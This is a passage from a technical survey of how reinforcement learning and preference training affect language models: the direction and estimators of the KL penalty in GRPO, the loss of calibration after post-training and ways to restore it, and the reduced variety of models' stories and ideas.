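Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions in a mathematics experiment in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty and measured pass@16, which rewards useful variety. Reverse KL scored higher on five of six benchmarks, including MATH500 (84.8% against 75.6%) and AIME 2024 (32.2% against 22.3%). The researchers suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

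However, subtracting an average value from the penalty, a common way to reduce noise, lowered reverse KL's MATH500 score to 68.3%, a larger change than switching the KL direction made.

Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, found the opposite when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. Their penalty used a moving average of the policy's past weights as the reference. Average accuracy across seven datasets was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Adding a term that shifts probability away from the most likely tokens raised the reverse-KL result to 42.5% but barely changed the forward-KL result. Forward KL may therefore have helped by keeping entropy higher, which developers can also achieve in other ways.

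### When the estimator changes the direction

Some developers who intend to use reverse KL in fact train with the gradient of forward KL. An exact calculation compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so software usually estimates the divergence from the sampled token alone. With *w* as that token's reference probability divided by its policy probability, Zhang and Ba compare three common estimators:

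| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log *w* | reverse KL | zero |
| K2 | (log *w*)²/2 | a different quantity | reverse KL |
| K3 | *w* − 1 − log *w* | reverse KL | forward KL |

K1 and K3 both equal the reverse KL on average, but differentiating them directly at sampled tokens gives the wrong gradient because it ignores how changing the policy changes which tokens are sampled. Subtracting K1 from the reward, as InstructGPT did, gives the correct reverse-KL gradient. GRPO normally uses K3 as a loss, so a GRPO run described as using reverse KL may follow the forward-KL gradient instead.

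The difference is greatest for tokens that training has made rare. Suppose the reference gives each of two tokens 50%, but the policy now gives one of them only 1%. The forward-KL gradient pushes that token's logit up with a strength of 0.49, compared with 0.045 for the reverse-KL gradient. With K3, almost all of the forward-KL push comes from responses in which the policy samples the rare token, and a small group may not include any.

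K3 also changes the calculated target distribution. If each answer were one token long and GRPO did not rescale its rewards, training with K3 would have the same optimum as training with a forward-KL penalty. In the 80–20 example with β = 0.1, the minority's answer would keep 3.5% of the probability instead of 0.0001%.

Longer responses introduce another error. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so how far the rest of the response diverges from the reference. Yao and colleagues show that the usual token-by-token loss leaves out this effect for both directions of the KL penalty. Their correction adds the later log-ratios to each token's penalty. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 51.3% to 63.9%, though results for smaller models were mixed.

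Zhang and Ba recommend the token-by-token penalty for long reasoning. In their search experiment, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. The methods also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

### Separating direction from strength

Researchers could test whether the direction or the strength of the KL penalty matters more by training copies of one model on the same problems and rewards, varying only the penalty's direction and its coefficient β. They would need several random seeds and an estimator with the correct gradient for each direction, such as those Zhang and Ba constructed. They should compare runs with equal pass@1, because the same β has a different effect in each direction.

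Direction would matter if forward-KL runs had higher pass@256 than reverse-KL runs with the same pass@1. If both sets of runs fell along the same curve, a developer could get the same result by changing β. GX-Chen and colleagues tried a range of β in both directions, but their task was choosing between 1 and 2, which is much simpler than a reasoning problem.

The researchers could also fine-tune a copy of the starting model on correct answers sampled from the original, which minimises forward KL towards the starting model filtered to correct answers. If this copy kept more variety among correct answers than the runs with a forward-KL penalty did at the same pass@1, how training approaches its target would matter more than the direction of the penalty.

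## What sharper training does to calibration

A policy that concentrates on one answer gives that answer a high probability whether or not it is correct. After preference training, a language model's probabilities for its answers therefore usually overstate how often those answers are correct. The confidence a model expresses in words can behave differently, and developers can train it separately.

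### Measuring calibration

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m - \mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *q* in an answer and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

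$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (q_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has 90% confidence in five answers, of which four are right, and 60% confidence in the other five, of which two are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes 0.01 at 90% confidence and 0.16 at 60%, while each wrong answer contributes 0.81 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%. The total is 2.25, so the score is 0.225.

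A third measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
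| 60% in every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The Brier score penalises this model because it depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence

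On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read a model's confidence directly from its token probabilities for the letters A to D. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 30%, "The capital is Paris" 10% and "Lyon" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of 50%, but the model gives the answer Paris 90% of the time.

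Agreement among samples measures that 90%. Researchers draw many responses, group those with the same meaning and use the largest group's share as the confidence. Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80%" or "very likely".

Sharpening a policy over answers directly raises token probabilities and agreement between samples, but it doesn't necessarily raise stated confidence. A policy that writes "60%" every time has zero entropy and may still be well calibrated, as in Christiano's argument for always answering "probably".

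### Why a small β causes overconfidence

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to 60% reduces its average loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 when there are two possible answers). They argue that pre-training leaves few such easy improvements unmade, as long as the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing.

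Reward training has no such pressure. Suppose a calibrated reference model faces equal numbers of three kinds of two-option question, and its preferred option is right 55%, 70% or 90% of the time. Raters always prefer the right option, but the reward model knows no more about the exceptions than the reference model does. The best-fitting reward gap is then the log-odds that the preferred option is right. Putting this gap into the target distribution gives

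$$\text{target odds} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

where *p* is the chance that the preferred option is right.

| Chance of being right | Reference confidence | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 90% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | over 99.99% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The preferred option is the same in every column, so the most likely answer is right equally often in each. Ranking the questions by confidence also gives the same order. Dividing the log-odds by 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1, would restore calibration exactly. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* predicts overconfidence from the same formula, and raising the weight on entropy improved its models' calibration.

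Preference training can also remove cautious wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.0, statements with words that stress certainty 0.8, and hedged statements −1.9. If a plain and a hedged answer differed by 5.9 points, the target distribution would multiply the plain answer's odds by about 360 even at β = 1. Raising the sampling temperature to its maximum did not reverse the models' preference for words that stress certainty over hedges.

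### Early measurements

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The larger base models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse.

They also ran a quick experiment on models trained with RLHF, which at first looked badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

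OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 in 2023, measured on a subset of MMLU. Before post-training, the model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE rose to 0.074.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked in *Just Ask for Calibration* whether a model's stated confidence could replace these distorted probabilities. Many of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated these probabilities by sampling ten responses and counting how many agreed. The table shows GPT-4's calibration error.

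| | Agreement among ten samples | One answer with stated confidence | Four guesses with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Asking for several guesses improved calibration most on the two harder datasets, perhaps because the model has to divide its confidence among alternatives. Stated confidence was not better calibrated for every model. With a single guess, Claude 1's stated confidence on SciQ was worse calibrated than the agreement among its answers (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama 2 improved less consistently than GPT-4.

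### Measurements since 2025

More recent models show the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-trained versions of six models on MMLU.

| | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: trained | ECE: base | ECE: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
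| Qwen3 4B | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated after training. Calibration error rose by 0.16 on average. The chat format accounts for only about 0.03 of that, since most of the rise remained when the researchers gave the trained models the base models' prompt. These figures cover the probabilities of all four options, while Kadavath and colleagues counted only the most likely one, so the two sets of errors are not directly comparable.

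Stated confidence was also less well calibrated after training, and mostly less well calibrated than the option probabilities. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage, the trained models' ECE was between 0.41 and 0.71. The test was demanding because it presented every option, including the three wrong ones, in turn as the model's own answer. Attributing the same answer to the user instead lowered stated confidence by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked for it, and improved calibration without retraining.

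A high average calibration error can hide the most harmful cases, which are wrong answers given with high confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), base models answered 22,267 factual questions and made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors each. Training raised confidence in many wrong answers above 95%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral Nemo 12B. A system that filters out only low-confidence answers would let these errors through.

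Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which training stage causes overconfidence, measuring agreement among 50 responses to each question. The base model and the SFT version were fairly well calibrated, but the version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly overconfident. This fits their explanation, since SFT uses the same kind of loss as pre-training.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on a mathematics competition. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so its confidence differed little between easy and hard problems.

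Evidence is mixed on how well reasoning models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Scale found that OpenAI's o1 answered 8% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 93%. The later o3 answered 20% correctly with 55% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and actual accuracy for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, against 0.48 for other models. A high correlation does not rule out overconfidence, which grew as tasks became harder.

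Developers also have little incentive to fix the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help a model's score.

### What one fitted temperature can repair

Temperature scaling is the standard way to repair calibration after training. Researchers take questions with known answers and choose the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit those answers. For Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a best temperature of 3.3. Both this value and Kadavath and colleagues' 2.5 are far below the 11 in the example above, perhaps because training stops short of its target and few preference pairs are multiple-choice questions.

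A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so the temperature acts directly on the probabilities that researchers want to correct. If training has multiplied all the log-odds by roughly the same factor, dividing them by that factor reverses the loss of calibration.

In a long answer, the same temperature also acts on grammar and wording. Suppose that at each of an answer's 20 tokens, the model gives 99% to the expected token and 1% to one alternative, so the whole text has a probability of 82%. At a temperature of 2.5, each 99% becomes 86%, and the probability of the text falls to about 5%. This lower figure does not measure how likely the fact in the answer is to be true.

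The required correction can also change within an answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measured confidence in each part of a long answer by its average token probability. The ECE of this measure rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end.

Short free-form answers are an intermediate case. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, fitted one token-level temperature and then measured agreement in meaning. The single temperature consistently improved calibration and worked better than more flexible corrections. A token-level setting may work because most of the uncertainty in a short answer lies in the few tokens that carry the fact.

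A temperature fitted to one subject often fails on another. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains a small addition to the model that predicts a separate temperature for each token. It reports 10 to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

### Restoring calibration by further training

Fine-tuning an aligned model can improve its calibration by changing the model itself rather than adjusting its output. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that training a model to favour one response in every pair also makes it settle on one letter in multiple-choice questions, even when that letter is wrong. They fine-tuned aligned models on questions and answers from the relevant subject, which lowered ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%.

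Too much fine-tuning for accuracy made the models overconfident again. For this case, Xiao and colleagues group answers by confidence, measure each group's accuracy and add a penalty that pulls the group's confidence towards its accuracy. They also describe a critical accuracy above which perfect calibration is impossible. This threshold is defined as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated version of the model can reach, so the theory does not predict its value.

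Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, want a correction that carries over to new subjects. Their method, CALM, trains the model to answer correctly while adjusting a separate shift and temperature for each token in the vocabulary to raise entropy on other questions. They report good calibration on both multiple-choice and open questions, especially outside the training subjects. Raising entropy helps only because aligned models are usually overconfident. It would worsen the calibration of an underconfident model, and one cannot tell from entropy alone when confidence has fallen far enough.

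Ordinary SFT may be enough for good calibration in some cases. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, on the same data with SFT, GRPO or DPO. The SFT version reached an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 across seven benchmarks. GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

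Developers can also make calibration part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q*. Its reward is the outcome *o* minus the squared error of its confidence:

$$R = o - (q - o)^2$$

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

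$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best policy states its true chance of success. The first term rises with *p*, so the best policy also chooses the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, a model could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty would cause the same problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence.

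Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. One training set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. The table shows results on this task and the average over six tasks not used in training.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE |
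|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose towards the model's high confidence. On the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. RLCR also helped in mathematics, where its ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward alone.

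Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR models sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

RLCR made the model's stated confidence better calibrated without a KL penalty, so a small or zero β does not prevent this if the reward favors calibration.

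Several later methods change how the model learns its confidence. According to *CALIBER* (2026), one of them, COREA, compares confidence with the average accuracy of a group of responses to the same question, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong result. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) finds that even after training for calibration, models mostly state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence, so training can adjust it smoothly.

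Bunching of stated confidence values also slows learning. If every sampled response states 95%, reinforcement learning has no lower number to reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning to teach the model a wider range of confidence values, and reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks.

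Long answers need a confidence level for each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) finds that adding a Brier score to GRPO works poorly for such answers, because the sampled responses make different claims, which accounts for most of the difference in their rewards. It instead builds preference pairs by correcting the confidence attached to the claims. Preference training can improve calibration when the preferred response in each pair is the better calibrated one.

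### Whether calibration is destroyed or only rescaled

If training only rescales confidence, right answers should still tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC tests this because it depends only on how answers rank by confidence, and *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) notes that temperature scaling leaves this ranking unchanged. That is exactly true for questions with two options, but with four the order of questions can shift slightly.

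The HotpotQA experiment is good evidence of rescaling. After training for correctness alone, the token probabilities of the answers had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a separate classifier trained to spot mistakes. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, but their scale was badly distorted. A single temperature also worked on three tests in 2022, which supports the same interpretation for multiple choice.

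In mathematics, however, the token probabilities of the answers had an AUROC of only 0.52. A reasoning model has usually reached a number before it writes its final answer, so it gives that number a high probability even if it is wrong. Agreement among separate attempts can still reveal uncertainty, though not always accurately. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were underconfident by this measure when they reasoned before answering, because the most common answer to a grade-school problem was almost always right but often had only a weak majority.

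Other results suggest that some useful information about confidence is lost. Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally made Llama 2 70B's probabilities less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) describes models that put almost all their probability on one token when answering scientific questions. It argues that the remaining differences between logits are mostly noise, so no temperature could recover useful confidence from them, but it did not test a range of temperatures.

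After RLVR, a model's stated confidence can be almost impossible to fix by rescaling. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) needed a temperature of about 48 to calibrate one model's stated confidence on medical questions. This turns a stated 100% into 62% and a stated 90% into 51%, and it leaves the model no better at choosing which questions to skip. But this weakness may predate reinforcement learning. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the base model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 before any reward training, so RLCR taught the model a skill it barely had at the start.

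## What sharper training does to creative work and the range of ideas

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They sent each model five requests for a story with no other details, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Lighthouses appeared in 51% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%, while 88% contained at least one word from a set of 11. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in a large collection of contemporary English novels.

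Someone who asks for one story would not notice the loss of variety. In *Generative AI mode collapse*, gwern argues that the problem persists partly because training improves the typical response, while the loss is visible only across many responses.

### Similarity within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each request from each of 25 models. They compared the responses by embedding similarity, where 1 means the closest possible match. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word.

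These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.11, but they share no topic. Jiang and colleagues call that figure a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimated a better baseline from 43 of the original models. It measured the similarity between pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Among all of Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs, 61% exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.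 The models therefore repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

The two teams also describe the repetition differently. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, they saw two main groups of responses, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons in the 43 models' responses. Rivers appeared in 90% and weaving in only 3%, and the rest used many other comparisons. In 15 newer models, rivers appeared in 80.5%. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so responses about it repeat more than usual.

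Neither team measured how varied people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many of them might give that answer too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Counting useful alternatives

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *NoveltyBench*. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. They drew ten responses to each prompt from each of 20 models and used a classifier to group responses that a user would find interchangeable. For example, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

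They also calculated the usefulness of each set of responses to someone who reads them in order and asks for another with probability *p* each time:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^{k}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here *k* is the number of responses, *u<sub>i</sub>* is the quality of response *i* from 1 to 10, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the response is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. With *p* at 0.8, a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores only 2.24 out of 10.

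| | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |

Smaller models usually gave more distinct answers than larger ones in the same family. The smallest Llama gave the most, but its utility was low because many of its answers were poor.

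Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the researchers named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published responses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want a consistent recommendation.

Three models roughly matched the human level of variety when they could see their previous answers and had to give a different one. Verbalized sampling draws out alternatives in a similar way. Telling the three models to be original had little effect.

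Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar limit when they reworded requests for metaphors. Asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its responses much more varied, as measured by embeddings. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance.

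### Plots in current models

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared whole plots. They took 44 Reddit writing prompts that people had written stories for and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Judges read a reference story and two others for the same prompt, then chose which of the two had a plot more similar to the reference.

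When a model had written the reference, human judges chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time. When a person had written the reference, the judges still chose a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though there were only 11 such comparisons.

The researchers used GPT-5 to judge stories from a larger set of models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. When the reference story was by a person, GPT-5 chose another person's story over a model's in only 6.8% of its most confident judgements. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that these models write a kind of average story, which is fairly close to each human story but leaves out the differences between them.

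They then showed each model all the earlier stories and asked for one as different from them as possible. The models' stories were still much closer to each other than to people's. This seems to conflict with the *NoveltyBench* result, but many of that benchmark's prompts need only a new name or recommendation, which may be easier than a new plot. The models' stories could also have become more varied while remaining closer to each other than to people's.

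### Isolating preference training

The similarities between finished products could come from pre-training, SFT, preference training or shared data. A clearer test compares versions of one model before and after each stage of training.

West and Potts (2025) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. In one test, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and an opponent who knew its probabilities searched the most likely one. A perfectly random player would be caught in one round out of seven (14%).

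| Share of rounds in which the model was caught | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33% | 25% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 59% | 47% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT and DPO | 75% | 65% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 78% | 67% |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | 57% | 69% |

SFT had the largest effect, but DPO made the model considerably more predictable still. DPO had the larger effect in rock-paper-scissors, where SFT lowered the net score (wins minus losses, as a percentage of rounds) by about 4 points for the 8B model and 6 for the 70B model, and DPO lowered it by about 10 and 13 more. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the trained models strongly favoured 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin.

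The same stages affect fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of published stories and had them write the rest. The table shows the results for more than 3,000 stories from *The New Yorker*. Unevenness measures how much the changes in topic between consecutive sentences vary in size. Variation in style is measured across stories, relative to the human authors.

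| | Human authors | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The human authors sometimes lingered on a subject and sometimes changed it abruptly, while the trained models changed topic in more even steps. Training also flattened the emotion in the models' writing. The base model overused conflict, which appeared in about 47% of its sentences, compared with 20% of the human ones. After all the training stages, conflict appeared in only 7.5% of sentences, and emotionally neutral sentences had risen from 13% to 45%, well above the human level of 29%.

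The comparison of style across stories was between one model and many authors, who naturally differ from each other, so Li and colleagues also measured how much five continuations of the same opening varied. SFT reduced this variation to 83% of the base model's level, and DPO caused a larger drop, to about 40%.

By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT caused most of the narrowing for Olmo 3 on WritingPrompts. They used a smaller model, had it write whole stories and measured differences in meaning, not style. The two studies suggest that SFT may determine much of what the stories are about, while preference training further restricts how the model tells them.

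Thennal D K and Hatzel's tests of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also suggest that preference training weakens the effect of sampling temperature. Judges matched the SFT version's stories with each other 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 77% of the time at 1.0. The same temperature increase had little effect after DPO or reinforcement learning.

*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) studies how much ideas vary across a population. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen the colour they associated with each of 199 words, then chosen again later. Each person's two choices for a word tended to be closer to each other than to other people's choices. The researchers tested whether language models show this pattern by simulating 150 participants with different prompts or higher temperatures.

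On a measure of the difference between variation within individuals and variation between them, people scored 15.8, far above any model. Alignment lowered the models' scores by only about 0.5 on average. In a second task, participants judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. The estimated probability that a population held more than one version of a concept fell by 0.08 with alignment. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

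Only some of Murthy and colleagues' five model pairs isolate the effect of preference training. Tulu 2 with and without DPO is a close comparison, but Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat also differ in SFT. The colour results leave out the Tulu 2 pair because the version without DPO gave too many invalid answers.

Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of OLMo 3 for the 11 words. At least one appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, compared with 88% of the generated stories. The model therefore did not simply copy the frequencies in its data. Training may have amplified a small preference for the words. Raters' preferences could be responsible only if the words were less common in the rejected DPO responses, which the researchers did not count. Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that alignment may steer models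 away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, which were common in the data.

These results show that preference training can make a model's output less varied than SFT alone does. None of these researchers varied β, so their results don't show how much of that loss a larger β would prevent.

### One good text and many similar ones

Preference training scores responses one at a time, so it can improve each story while making the stories more alike. The trained Olmo 3 models' stories were better and more alike than the base model's. Variety can also fall because bad responses disappear, so Shypula and colleagues counted only good responses when measuring it.

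Raters may also dislike the qualities that make a text original. West and Potts had people compare poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and two trained versions. The poems covered four topics, and people judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate tasks. They rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics, but they rated a trained model's poem the most pleasant every time and preferred the base model's poem overall on only one topic.

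Across all the poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Training on such preferences would reward pleasantness but not originality. The contests are a small test, with only five poems per model on each topic. They also compare the base model with finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training made the poems more pleasant.

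Reward models may give different scores to responses that people find equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. When they considered only responses of similar quality, the reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human rating. Some of this drop is a statistical effect, since removing the best and worst responses lowers almost any correlation. But if a reward model scores two equally good poems 0.3 apart, and the poems were equally likely to begin with, the target distribution at β = 0.1 makes the higher-scoring poem about 20 times as likely as the other.

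### People who write with models

A model's repetition can carry over into the work of people who use it for ideas. According to Li and colleagues, Doshi and Hauser found in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) that AI assistance improved individual stories but made them more alike. *Echoes in AI* (2025) also describes a study in which using language models made a group's argumentative essays less varied.

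Both effects can happen at once because each writer sees only their own conversation. Suppose ten people would each have invented a different plot that readers rate 6 out of 10. If a model suggests the same 7-out-of-10 plot to all of them, every story improves, but the number of plots falls from ten to one.

Comparing writing done with and without a model cannot show that preference training reduces variety, because any shared source of suggestions could do so. Padmakumar and He came closer to testing this by comparing essays that people wrote with help from different models. Shypula and colleagues report that these essays were less varied when written with an RLHF model than with a base model. But RLHF models have usually also gone through SFT, which may account for some of the difference.

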